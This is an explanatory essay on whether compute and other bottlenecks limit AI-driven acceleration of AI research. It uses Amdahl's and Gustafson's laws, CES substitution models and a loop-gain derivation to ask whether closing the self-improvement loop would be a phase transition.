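# Do returns to compensating for bottlenecks diminish, and would closing the AI self-improvement loop be a phase transition?

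## The question and the ideas it rests on

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), such as Anthropic and OpenAI, increasingly use their AI systems to do the research behind the next ones. How much this speeds up the research depends on what else the research needs, above all computer chips. If a laboratory had ten times as many automated researchers (copies of an AI system that do the work of research staff) but the same number of chips, it might progress ten times faster, about three times faster, or barely faster. A further tenfold increase in automated researchers might repeat the first gain or add almost nothing.

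If computing power hardly mattered, ten times the labour would make progress ten times faster. The middle answer comes from a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. In the formula, the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes both people and AI, and compute is the computing power used for research. With compute fixed, ten times the labour multiplies the pace by 10^0.55, or about 3.5. The next tenfold increase multiplies it by 3.5 again, so a hundred times the labour gives about 12.6 times the original pace.

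To illustrate the pessimistic answer, suppose the chips can run 100 experiments a week and the existing staff already prepare 80. Ten times as many staff would prepare enough to run all 100, an increase of 25%. A hundred times as many staff would still be limited to 100 experiments a week, though they might choose better ones.

The automated researchers work on AI itself, so their results can produce better automated researchers. If each round of improvement brings the next one sooner, the process accelerates on its own. But if a shortage of chips offsets most of each gain, AI becomes one more useful research tool. Some observers already compare it to the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

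### How AI research works

An improvement to an AI model usually begins as an idea, for instance that a model would learn faster if it saw easy examples before hard ones. An engineer writes code to implement the idea. The team then runs an experiment, training one small model with the change and one without it, and analyzes whether any difference between them is real, due to luck or caused by a bug. Ideas that pass this test go into a training run, the long and expensive computation that produces the next full-sized model. That model can then help with the next round of ideas.

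*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It divides the work of building AI roughly between research scientists and research engineers. Scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get chips. Engineers write and debug code, monitor experiments, and build datasets and simulated environments. AI systems at first helped mostly with engineering. One researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Developers had also begun to use language models on a massive scale to judge other models' outputs, which people once had to do.

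Automation reaches some steps before others, so a large gain in one step can produce a smaller gain in the final result. Anthropic states that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, points out that research increased by less than eight times, since coding is only part of the job.

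The research draws on four inputs:

- Labour is the work of people and of AI systems together.
- Experiment compute is the computing power that goes into testing ideas, as distinct from training the final model or serving it to customers. Automated researchers need chips to run on as well. The opening case leaves that cost aside and holds only experiment compute fixed.
- Data includes the text, images, records of human work and practice problems from which models learn.
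- Elapsed time counts separately because some steps cannot run side by side. In many fields, as Toner and colleagues note, even the best experts cannot simply think their way to an answer and must let the result of one experiment shape the next. If a training run takes six weeks, a thousand researchers who need its result wait six weeks, just as ten would.

### Bottlenecks and compensation

A bottleneck is the input or step that most limits the output of a process. The bottleneck can change as the process improves. If a laboratory automates its coding, its chips may become the limit, and if it then buys more chips, the limit may become the number of ideas worth testing. Toner and colleagues list computing power, data and tasks that resist automation as possible bottlenecks in AI research, and the workshop's participants disagreed about how much any of them would matter.

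Compensation means using more of an abundant input to make up for a scarce one that stays fixed, such as running many experiments to make up for weak research judgement. Suppose that a gifted scientist picks one successful idea in five and a mediocre one picks one in fifty. The mediocre scientist can match the gifted one by testing ten times as many ideas, if there are enough chips to run the tests. This works only when some of the ideas tested are good. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps on their own) were given the research questions of unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses and at recognising that an approach had failed, and more attempts of the same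 sort did not help. The experiment tested mid-2026 agents working alone, so its results may not apply to teams in which people choose the hypotheses and agents run the tests, which is probably the more common arrangement.

Researchers can compensate for scarce chips by finding better algorithms, which get more out of the same hardware. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in a newsletter on AI policy, cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that human research lets a laboratory get about four times as much from the same computing power each year. Amodei calls this a "compute multiplier". It is less clear whether a much larger research staff could find such improvements much faster, because finding them takes experiments that also need chips.

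Small experiments can likewise substitute for large ones. A team that lacks the computing power to test an idea on a full-sized model can test it on models a hundredth of the size and extrapolate. This takes far less computing, but some effects appear only at large scale. In those cases, even a thousand small experiments with consistent results can lead to the wrong conclusion.

In the last example, developers who run short of human-written data can have AI systems generate synthetic data. An employee of a leading AI company told the Georgetown workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have built by himself. These environments are simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives a score. Data about work the model has no examples of is harder to generate, and Toner and colleagues describe "last-mile"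 data, the real-world records that a particular job requires, as a possible bottleneck for the use of AI outside the laboratories.

The usual term for this in the literature is substitution. Inputs that easily replace one another are substitutes, and inputs that need one another are complements. "Returns to compensation" is not an established term. Here it means the percentage gain in research input (the combined effect of labour, chips and the rest) from one per cent more of the compensating input, with the scarce input fixed. This gain is written as s. In the formula that Tadepalli uses, s for labour is 0.55 at every scale. In the example of 100 weekly experiments, s falls to roughly zero once the chips are fully used.

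The percentage matters because "diminishing returns" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. The first is that each added researcher contributes less than the one before. This happens even if s stays at 0.55. A researcher added during the second tenfold increase in the workforce contributes, on average, only about a third as much as one added during the first. Yet both increases multiply the pace of research by 3.5. A self-reinforcing process grows by multiplication, so a steady percentage return can keep driving it even as each extra researcher contributes less. The second meaning is that s itself falls, which is a more serious obstacle because each multiplication of the workforce then produces a smaller multiplication of research.

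Progress can also slow because further progress becomes harder, even if a laboratory has an excellent substitute for every scarce input. Hyperdimensional gives the sceptics' example that ten times the computing power may raise a model's reliability from 90 to 99 per cent, while the next tenfold increase may raise it only to 99.9.

### Closing the loop

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design even better ones. In the passage Salvaggio quotes, Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

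The passage mentions only intellect as an input to designing machines. That may be enough for a thought experiment, but a modern laboratory also needs chips, data and time, and the argument has to hold even when these are scarce.

Closing the loop means that AI takes over the last steps of AI research that people had to do. Until then, better AI helps with only some of the work, and people have to do the rest. Afterwards, better AI supplies all the research labour for the next improvement. Journalists and developers often call the result recursive self-improvement, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines as an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human intervention. Closing the loop doesn't directly increase the other inputs. Research labour becomes abundant, perhaps enormously so, but the laboratory has the same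 chips as the day before, as in the opening case.

### Two senses of "phase transition"

In physics, a phase transition is a change in the state of a material at a particular temperature or pressure. Some transitions involve a jump. Water heated at sea-level pressure warms gradually until it reaches 100 °C, then boils into steam that fills about 1,600 times the volume. Other transitions are smooth. Iron loses its permanent magnetism above about 770 °C, and as it cools below that temperature, its magnetism grows smoothly from zero. The way the magnetism depends on temperature changes at that point, even though the magnetism itself doesn't jump.

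When people apply "phase transition" to AI, they may mean either a regime change or a step change. A regime change is like the iron. It happens when the loop gain passes 1 and stays there, so that acceleration sustains itself. Loop gain is the strength of the feedback from better AI to faster AI progress, relative to the rising difficulty of further progress. An observer might notice nothing on the day the gain passes 1, and the acceleration would show only over the following months. A step change is like the boiling water, with the speed of research jumping when the last missing piece is supplied.

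Either can happen without the other. If agents finish a round of research in one hour and then wait 24 hours for a person to approve the next, they complete a round every 25 hours. If a machine takes over the approval and decides at once, the rounds come 25 times as fast, provided the chips can handle the work. This is a step change, but the laboratory may then stay at its new speed for years if each further improvement is harder to find than the last.

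Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, similarly separates these questions. It considers how long the shift from human-driven to AI-driven progress takes, and how much faster progress is just after the shift than just before it. Whether progress then keeps accelerating is a separate question, and the note's answer depends on whether doubling cumulative research inputs more than doubles the output. Hyperdimensional expresses doubt that automation will come as one recognisable event, and suggests that in an important sense it is already under way. If that is right, a sharp step is less likely, but a gradual approach could still end in a regime change.

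### Automation in late 2026

AI does much of the work at the leading laboratories, and people still direct it. Salvaggio cites Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had written 80 per cent of the company's merged code by May 2026, but that figure covers only one step of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three measures, including a broader one of how much AI research and development AI itself performs. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of that work at Anthropic. Both numbers come from the company. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided an outside check. It found models improving at about twice their earlier pace, although Anthropic redacted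 most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to The Indian Express, METR traced much of the speed-up to researchers who use AI as an assistant, and it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

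## Amdahl's law, and what changes when inputs can replace each other

When AI writes most of a laboratory's code but people still choose the experiments, some steps of the research have become much faster and others have hardly changed. Computer engineers faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when some hoped to build faster machines by joining many processors together. Extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run side by side, because the rest have to run in order.

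### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were "housekeeping", or data management, and that this share had barely changed in ten years (Amdahl, 1967). He thought a special-purpose machine might halve the share but would very probably not cut it by two-thirds. Housekeeping also seemed to be sequential, so extra processors would not speed it up. If a fifth of a job cannot go any faster, the whole job can run at most five times as fast. Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times.

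His paper has no equations, but the formula that now bears his name follows quickly. Suppose a job takes one unit of time and a share f of it becomes k times faster. The unchanged part still takes 1 − f and the accelerated part takes f/k, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

However large k becomes, the speed-up stays below 1/(1 − f).

Suppose a research project has ten steps that each take a tenth of the time, and AI can do some of them 100 times faster than people do. If AI does five steps, the project takes 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505 of its old time, making it 1.98 times faster. If AI does nine, the project takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of its old time, making it 9.2 times faster. If AI does all ten, the project is 100 times faster. Automating the tenth step multiplies the speed by 10.9, more than automating the first nine combined. If people still do the tenth step, even an infinitely fast AI would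 raise the speed-up only from 9.2 to 10. Amdahl made the same point about computers, arguing that effort spent speeding up the parallel part is wasted unless the sequential part speeds up by nearly as much.

### Gustafson's reply

The calculation assumes that the amount of work in every step stays the same. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) reported results that seemed to break the law. His group at Sandia National Laboratories had run three engineering and physics programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. The sequential parts made up 0.4 to 0.8% of the running time. Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 for those shares, but the group reported 1,016 to 1,021.

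Gustafson's explanation was that people rarely buy a machine a thousand times more powerful to run the same problem. They choose a finer grid or more time steps, and so do more work in the same running time. The parallel work grows with the machine, while loading and start-up take about as long as before. If s′ is the sequential share of the time on the parallel machine and N is the number of processors, a single processor would take s′ + (1 − s′) × N times as long to do the same work. Gustafson called this ratio the scaled speed-up.

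Suppose AI does nine steps of the ten-step project at 100 times the old rate, and the project takes as long as it did before. If the team divides that time so that a tenth goes to the human step and nine tenths to the automated ones, it does 0.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.1 times as much work, compared with 9.2 times under Amdahl's formula.

Both numbers are correct, because they describe different projects. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* attributes the gap to how each formula measures the sequential share. Gustafson's formula uses the share of time on the faster system. If the team had done the enlarged project entirely by hand, the human step would have taken about 0.1% of the time, and Amdahl's formula with that share also gives 90.1.

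The important part of Gustafson's reply is therefore that people do more of a kind of work when it takes less time. But 90 times as much work need not mean 90 times as much progress. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) distinguishes between scaling up the work and scaling up the problem, because in many scientific calculations the work grows faster than the problem does. If the work grows with the cube of the problem's size, a problem ten times as large takes a thousand times as much work. Likewise, a laboratory whose people still choose every experiment could put 90 times as much coding and analysis into each one. The experiments would probably be better, but hardly 90 times better.

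### Averaging fast and slow steps

Amdahl's and Gustafson's formulas are two ways of averaging the speeds of the steps. Amdahl's is the harmonic mean: average the times, then convert the result back into a speed. Gustafson's is the ordinary arithmetic mean of the speeds. Between them lies the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten speeds and takes the tenth root. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses a single formula that covers all three. Benjamin Jones is an economist at Northwestern University who studies innovation. For ten steps with speeds v₁ to v₁₀, the formula is

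overall speed = ((v₁^ρ + … + v₁₀^ρ) / 10)^(1/ρ)

The formula gives the harmonic mean when ρ is −1 and the arithmetic mean when ρ is 1, and it approaches the geometric mean as ρ approaches 0. The lower ρ is, the more the slowest steps limit overall speed.

| Steps that AI does 100 times faster | Harmonic mean (ρ = −1) | Geometric mean (ρ = 0) | Arithmetic mean (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |
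| 9 | 9.2 | 63 | 90.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gain from the tenth step | 10.9 times | 1.6 times | 1.1 times |

With the harmonic mean, the team does not compensate at all. It saves time on the automated steps but still waits for the tenth. With the arithmetic mean, extra work on the automated steps fully makes up for the slow one. The geometric mean describes partial compensation, as when more thorough analysis partly makes up for badly chosen experiments. All three columns end at 100, but they differ greatly in how much of the gain comes with the last step. If compensation is hard, a laboratory can automate 90% of its research and still see most of the acceleration only when it automates the rest.

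Jones also lets the laboratory shift money between steps. Once nine of the ten steps are 100 times more productive, it makes sense to spend less on them and more on the step that people still do. In his model with ρ = −1, the human step gets about five times its former budget, and the overall speed-up rises from 9.2 to 27.7. Automating the tenth step then multiplies the speed by 3.6 instead of 10.9. Shifting money helps only if it buys more of the slow step. Five times as many reviewers can read five times as many proposals, but it is less clear that five chief scientists choose better experiments than one.

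Economists call models of this kind weak-link models, because the tasks that improve least have the most influence on the result. Jones observes that equipment and other non-labour inputs make up about a third of research spending. If those inputs became infinitely productive at everything they already do, research would speed up only by a factor of 2.25 at ρ = −1. If AI could do just half of those tasks, and the other half still needed microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings, the factor would be 1.44. If infinitely productive machines also took over 90% of the tasks people do now, research could speed up by a factor of as much as 225. A tenfold acceleration would require them to take over roughly half of people's tasks. In these calculations, the share of tasks that AI can do matters more than how well it does them.

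It is hard to say how low ρ is. Jones cites his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of research teams in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found that ρ was negative in every field and close to −1 in the median field, but they compared combinations of people, not of people and machines.

He also points out that his computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that he could not invert by hand in a lifetime, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This is good evidence against easy substitution but much weaker evidence against ρ = 0. Suppose such calculations had been 1% of the work and became a million times faster. Research would then go about 10,000 times faster at ρ = 1, which clearly did not happen, but only 15% faster at ρ = 0, which might easily go unnoticed over several decades.

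Jones thinks a superintelligent AI could greatly speed up fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design, but might do much less for drug development, which depends on physical experiments. AI research has features of both, since most of its tasks are cognitive but its experiments need chips.

### Labour, chips and the ceiling

The same formula works for two inputs in place of ten steps. Economists call it a CES function, for constant elasticity of substitution. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research:

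Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute, L is research labour including AI, and α is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ means σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. The opening case used this form, with labour^0.55 and compute^0.45.

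If both inputs equal 1 today, the ceiling is the value Y approaches as L grows without limit and K stays at 1. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, because it equals 1 divided by a growing number. That leaves only the compute term, so Y approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights, this is 0.5^(−5) = 32 at ρ = −0.2 and 0.5^(−2.5) = 5.7 at ρ = −0.4. Forethought rounds these to about 30 and 6 times today's pace, limits that no number of automated researchers, however clever, could exceed without more chips.

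The table shows how the pace approaches its ceiling when compute stays fixed and has a weight of one half.

| Research labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 | 1.33 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 20 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 | 2 |

At ρ = 0, each added researcher contributes less than the one before, but s, the return to compensation, stays at 0.5 and the pace keeps rising as labour grows. When ρ is negative, s falls as labour grows. At ρ = −0.2, for example, s falls from 0.5 today to 0.2 when labour is 1,000 times today's level, and to about 0.09 when it is 100,000 times today's level, where 1% more labour raises the pace by less than 0.1%.

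The top row of the table shows why economists struggle to settle the matter with data. When labour only doubles, a world with no ceiling and a world with a ceiling of six differ by about 2%, well within the error of most measurements. Forethought notes that studies of ρ often cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several factors of ten. The value of −0.4 comes from one such study, of US manufacturing. Forethought thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, partly because better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments.

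The ceiling also depends heavily on the compute weight α, which gets less attention than ρ. At ρ = −0.2, raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 would lower the ceiling from 32 to about 6, while lowering α to 0.3 would raise it to about 410. An estimate of ρ alone therefore gives little information about the maximum speed.

### Other reasons for diminishing returns

A fall in s is a diminishing return to compensation. It happens because some other input is scarce, and more chips would reverse the fall. Two other effects can look similar from outside, because in each case a lab adds effort and gets less than it hoped.

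One is a diminishing return to parallel effort, because people or machines working at the same time get in each other's way or duplicate work. Amdahl calculated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver 1.8 times the performance, because each would sometimes have to wait for the other to finish using the memory. In research the usual problem is duplication. Suppose there are 100 equally promising ideas and each agent picks one at random, without knowing what the others have picked. Ten agents will test between nine and ten different ideas on average. A hundred agents will test about 63, and a thousand will test practically all 100, most of them many times. Extra chips would let the agents run all these tests but would not make them choose different ideas. Better coordination would help only until every idea had an agent working on it.

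The other effect is that ideas get harder to find as a field advances. In Jones's model, the pace of progress is the research input multiplied by Z^φ, where Z is the technology's current level. The percentage growth rate from a given amount of research is therefore proportional to Z^(φ−1). If φ is 0, each doubling of the technology halves the growth rate that the same research produces. Jones cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) as evidence that φ is below 1, both for the whole economy and for Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He concludes that a surge in AI abilities would probably raise growth more at first than later. Neither chips nor coordination stops ideas from getting harder to find, although a much larger research effort can outweigh the effect for a time.

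These effects compound. In the opening case, ten times the research labour made progress 3.5 times faster. If duplication meant that ten times as many agents did only five times as much useful work, progress would be only about 2.4 times faster. The next improvements would also be harder to find. Someone who saw only that a tenfold workforce had brought disappointing progress could not tell which effect was responsible.

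### Chollet and the moving bottleneck

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, based his general case against runaway AI partly on bottlenecks in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes the essay's conclusion that self-improving systems run into bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions, so in practice they improve along a straight line or an S-shaped curve. Chollet considers human civilisation to be one of these self-improving systems. In an interview on the AI Podcast, *François Chollet*, he explained that no system exists in isolation, so improving one part turns another part into the bottleneck, and he gave science as his example.

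The ten-step project behaves this way when compensation is hard. After AI takes over nine steps, the tenth limits the project's speed. But this explains only why each improvement yields less than expected. Progress stays linear only if each new bottleneck also takes so long to remove that the faster steps bring no lasting acceleration. Amdahl himself pointed out that computer designers had overcome one obstacle after another, even though it was hard to foresee how they would overcome the next. Crivello also rejects the historical premise of linear progress, arguing that civilisation's progress has already been exponential.

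Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) answered the essay point by point. Chollet had argued that a mind depends on its surroundings, and that a human brain without human culture develops little intelligence. Yudkowsky agreed that minds depend on their environment but doubted that this put a low limit on AI. His main example was the board game Go. Human masters learn from other players and from a long record of past games, and the program AlphaGo started from such a record. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started without any human games and played far better than any human after three days of playing against itself.

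Here, computing compensated for a lack of human experience. This worked because a computer needs little compute to play a game of Go and determine the winner without error. Testing a proposed change to a large AI model takes more compute, and the chips are scarce. The example therefore applies better to a shortage of human data than to a shortage of compute for experiments.

### Newman and the AI 2027 forecast

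*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes a series of milestones such as a "superhuman coder" and a "superhuman AI researcher". AI speeds up research more at each milestone, reaching 25-fold with the superhuman researcher and as much as 2,000-fold with its successors. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman objected that activities in which AI gave little help would keep the speed-up well below these figures. By Amdahl's formula, a 25-fold speed-up is possible only if those activities make up less than 4% of the work, and a 2,000-fold speed-up only if they make up less than 0.05%.

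One of the scenario's authors replied that their analysis already took bottlenecks into account, but acknowledged a great deal of uncertainty. Ryan Greenblatt replied in more detail that each milestone refers to the weakest ability that could hold research back, so a system counts as a superhuman AI researcher only when it can do the whole job, including whatever would otherwise be the bottleneck. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman accepted this and withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. He added that he might now expect the milestones to take longer to reach.

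Newman had imagined an AI that did nine of the project's ten steps, but the forecast was about one that did all ten. The AI doesn't have to be better than people at the tenth step. If it does that step equally well but 30 times faster, and the other nine steps are 100 times faster, the whole project runs about 81 times faster. The objection from Amdahl's law then becomes a question of when the acceleration happens. If the last few steps are the hardest to automate, the law gives reason to expect only modest gains until AI masters them, but little reason to doubt a large acceleration after that. Some of Newman's remaining doubts are about those steps, particularly "messy" tasks without a clear measure of success. He also pointed out that nobody had publicly listed everything that goes into making a new model, from building datasets to designing tests, so nobody could say how many steps there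 were.

He also remained sceptical about the largest speed-ups because, even with full automation, the AI researchers would have to achieve them with a more or less fixed supply of chips, human data and outside experts. A commenter he quotes thought that better research judgement could compensate. The commenter estimated that the median employee of an AI company uses computing power about ten times less effectively than the best one, and that an AI far beyond the best might make the same chips more than 100 times as useful. The second figure extrapolates from differences among people to an ability that no person has, and the commenter acknowledged that it looks aggressive.

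Another reply in the same discussion uses the example of an imaginary AI company with plenty of chips but only 300 mediocre researchers, who think and write code 100 times more slowly than normal. The company would surely fall far behind OpenAI. By this argument, if worse and slower researchers can cause such a large slowdown, better and faster ones should bring a large speed-up.

This inference holds at ρ = 0. With equal weights, a hundredfold cut in labour then makes progress ten times slower, and a hundredfold increase makes it ten times faster. The inference fails when the inputs are complements. At ρ = −0.4, the cut makes progress about 25 times slower, but the increase makes it only 3.9 times faster. The slow company lacks researchers and the fast one lacks chips, so we can infer little about the second from the first. The commenter conceded that the symmetry might not be exact but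 doubted that it broke down badly. That depends on ρ, which the thought experiment cannot determine.

### Lambert and lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 Interconnects essay, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees with believers in rapid self-improvement that AI is automating engineering and will automate basic model research too. But he expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect, because friction takes away a growing part of each gain.

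Some of this friction comes from tasks that AI does badly. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error on a test set. Lambert thinks the best researchers do the harder work of making many ideas function together in one model without harming its other abilities. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the later stage of training that prepares a model for use, lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance. He cites AutoML as a precedent, a field that tried to automate the design of AI models when he was a doctoral student. It attracted great enthusiasm but never changed his job. This is Amdahl's argument applied to research in which the hard steps are a large part of the work.

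Lambert also mentions Amdahl's law, but he applies it to the number of agents. A researcher who moves from writing code by hand to directing three or four agents gains a great deal. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40 agents, but few could think of worthwhile tasks for 300 or 400 every day. The limit here is the attention of the person in charge, and an AI that took over the direction of research would remove it. Lambert's other reason would still apply, which is that copies of the same model, or similar models, tend to propose similar solutions, so 10,000 of them may contribute far fewer than 10,000 different ideas.

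A third source of friction is the organisation itself, where people compete for computing power and research leaders decide who gets it. Lambert thinks this has little effect on the speed of progress, but that it makes companies unlikely to leave billions of dollars' worth of chips to AI systems working entirely on their own.

Lambert's strongest evidence concerns the number of agents more than their quality. If a laboratory only added copies of today's models, duplicated work and scarce chips would probably reduce the gain from each further tenfold increase, much as he expects. But the loop he argues against also produces better models, which might choose better experiments and duplicate less of each other's work. Lambert doubts that improvement on narrow tasks will carry over to that kind of judgement. He supports this with his experience of training models, but does not measure how much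 is lost from one generation to the next.

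## When a closed loop sustains its own acceleration

Lambert expects friction to reduce the gain from every round of improvement. But a loop can lose a good deal in each round and still accelerate if a 1% improvement in AI speeds up research by more than it raises the difficulty of finding the next improvement.

### Deriving the loop gain

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research labour a fixed stock of chips can supply. If A doubles, the same chips do the work of twice as many automated researchers. Let F be research input, the CES combination of labour and experiment compute from the previous section. A simple model of the growth rate of A is

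g = F^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures the returns to parallel effort. It is 1 if doubling the research input doubles the pace of progress, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β, which is 1 − φ in Jones's notation, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1/3, the same research produces half the growth rate once software is eight times better.

Suppose that AI now does all the research labour, so labour grows in proportion to A, while experiment compute stays fixed. A 1% improvement in software then has these effects:

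1. Research labour rises by 1%.
2. Research input rises by s per cent, where s is the return to compensation.
3. The extra input raises the growth rate by λs per cent.
4. Harder ideas lower the growth rate by β per cent.

The net change is λs − β per cent, so progress accelerates when λs is larger than β. The loop gain is the ratio λs/β. At a gain of 1, software grows exponentially and each doubling takes as long as the last. Doublings get shorter above 1 and longer below it. The ratio does not depend on the current speed of progress, so a laboratory can move very fast with a gain below 1 or slowly with a gain above it.

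### A worked example

The following numbers make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates. Let λ = 1 and β = 1/3, give labour and compute equal weights, fix compute at 1, and let labour equal A, which starts at 1. The unit of time is the initial e-folding time, which is how long software would take to improve by a factor of e (about 2.72) at its starting growth rate. Three laboratories differ only in ρ, the parameter that sets how easily labour replaces compute. The last column shows steady exponential growth for comparison.

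| | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | Steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop gain at the start | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Software level at which the gain falls to 1 | never | 32 | 5.7 | always 1 |
| Peak growth rate, relative to the start | no limit | 1.33 | 1.15 | 1 |
| Software level after 1 unit of time | 2.99 | 2.95 | 2.92 | 2.72 |
| After 3 units | 64 | 38 | 27 | 20 |
| After 5 units | 47,000 | 470 | 170 | 150 |
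| After 6 units | infinite | 1,400 | 330 | 400 |

At ρ = 0, research input is A^(1/2), so the growth rate is A^(1/2 − 1/3), or A^(1/6). The return to compensation stays at 0.5 and the gain at 1.5. Solving the equation gives A = 1/(1 − t/6)^6, which becomes infinite after six units of time. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must stop applying before then, though perhaps only after an enormous improvement.

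At ρ = −0.2, s equals 1/(1 + A^0.2). It starts at 0.5 and falls to 1/3 when A reaches 32, which brings the gain down to 1. Growth peaks there at 1.33 times its initial rate and then declines, returning to the initial rate when software is about 1,400 times better than at the start. At ρ = −0.4 the gain reaches 1 when A is only 5.7, and growth peaks at 1.15 times its initial rate. (The previous section gave 32 and 5.7 as ceilings on the pace of research. They reappear here as software levels only because of the numbers chosen for β and the weights.)

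After one unit of time, all three laboratories have a gain above 1 and their software differs by only about 2%, too little to show which one will keep accelerating. A regime change therefore requires the gain to rise above 1 and stay there.

Whether the gain stays above 1 depends on whether s keeps falling. If s fell from 0.5 to 0.4 and then levelled off, the gain would settle at 1.2 and the acceleration would continue. This can't happen under a CES function with negative ρ, because s then falls all the way to zero, but real research may not follow a CES function over such a range. The gain also depends on β, the difficulty of finding ideas. With β = 0.2, the laboratory at ρ = −0.2 would keep its gain above 1 until software was about 1,000 times better. With β = 0.5, its gain would start at 1 and drop immediately.

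### Evidence from past software progress

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate the strength of the loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their measure, r, is the number of times software doubles when the cumulative research on it doubles. It corresponds to λ/β in the model above, the loop gain before allowing for scarce compute. The threshold is again 1.

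They explain it with a toy example in which automated researchers write papers, and enough papers double the number of researchers that the same chips can run. One researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling needs two papers, which takes two months. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the second needs six papers from two researchers, which takes three months, and the third takes four and a half months, so progress keeps slowing. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers, the second takes a month and a half, and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. These times add up to eight months, by which point the toy model has produced infinitely many doublings. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates if the number of papers needed for a doubling grows more slowly than the workforce, which doubles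 each time, and slows if it grows faster.

Eth and Davidson take their empirical evidence mostly from the research group Epoch AI, which compared improvements in algorithms with growth in the number of researchers. The best-studied case is computer vision, where the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch's median estimate of r there is 1.4, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need to learn, 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems, and 1.1 for linear programming.

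Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures upward. Gains from better training methods multiply with gains from later improvements, such as fine-tuning or software that lets a model use tools, and they think this could as much as double r. Entirely new abilities, which efficiency measures don't capture, could plausibly double it again. Their best guess is that r is currently between about 1 and 4.

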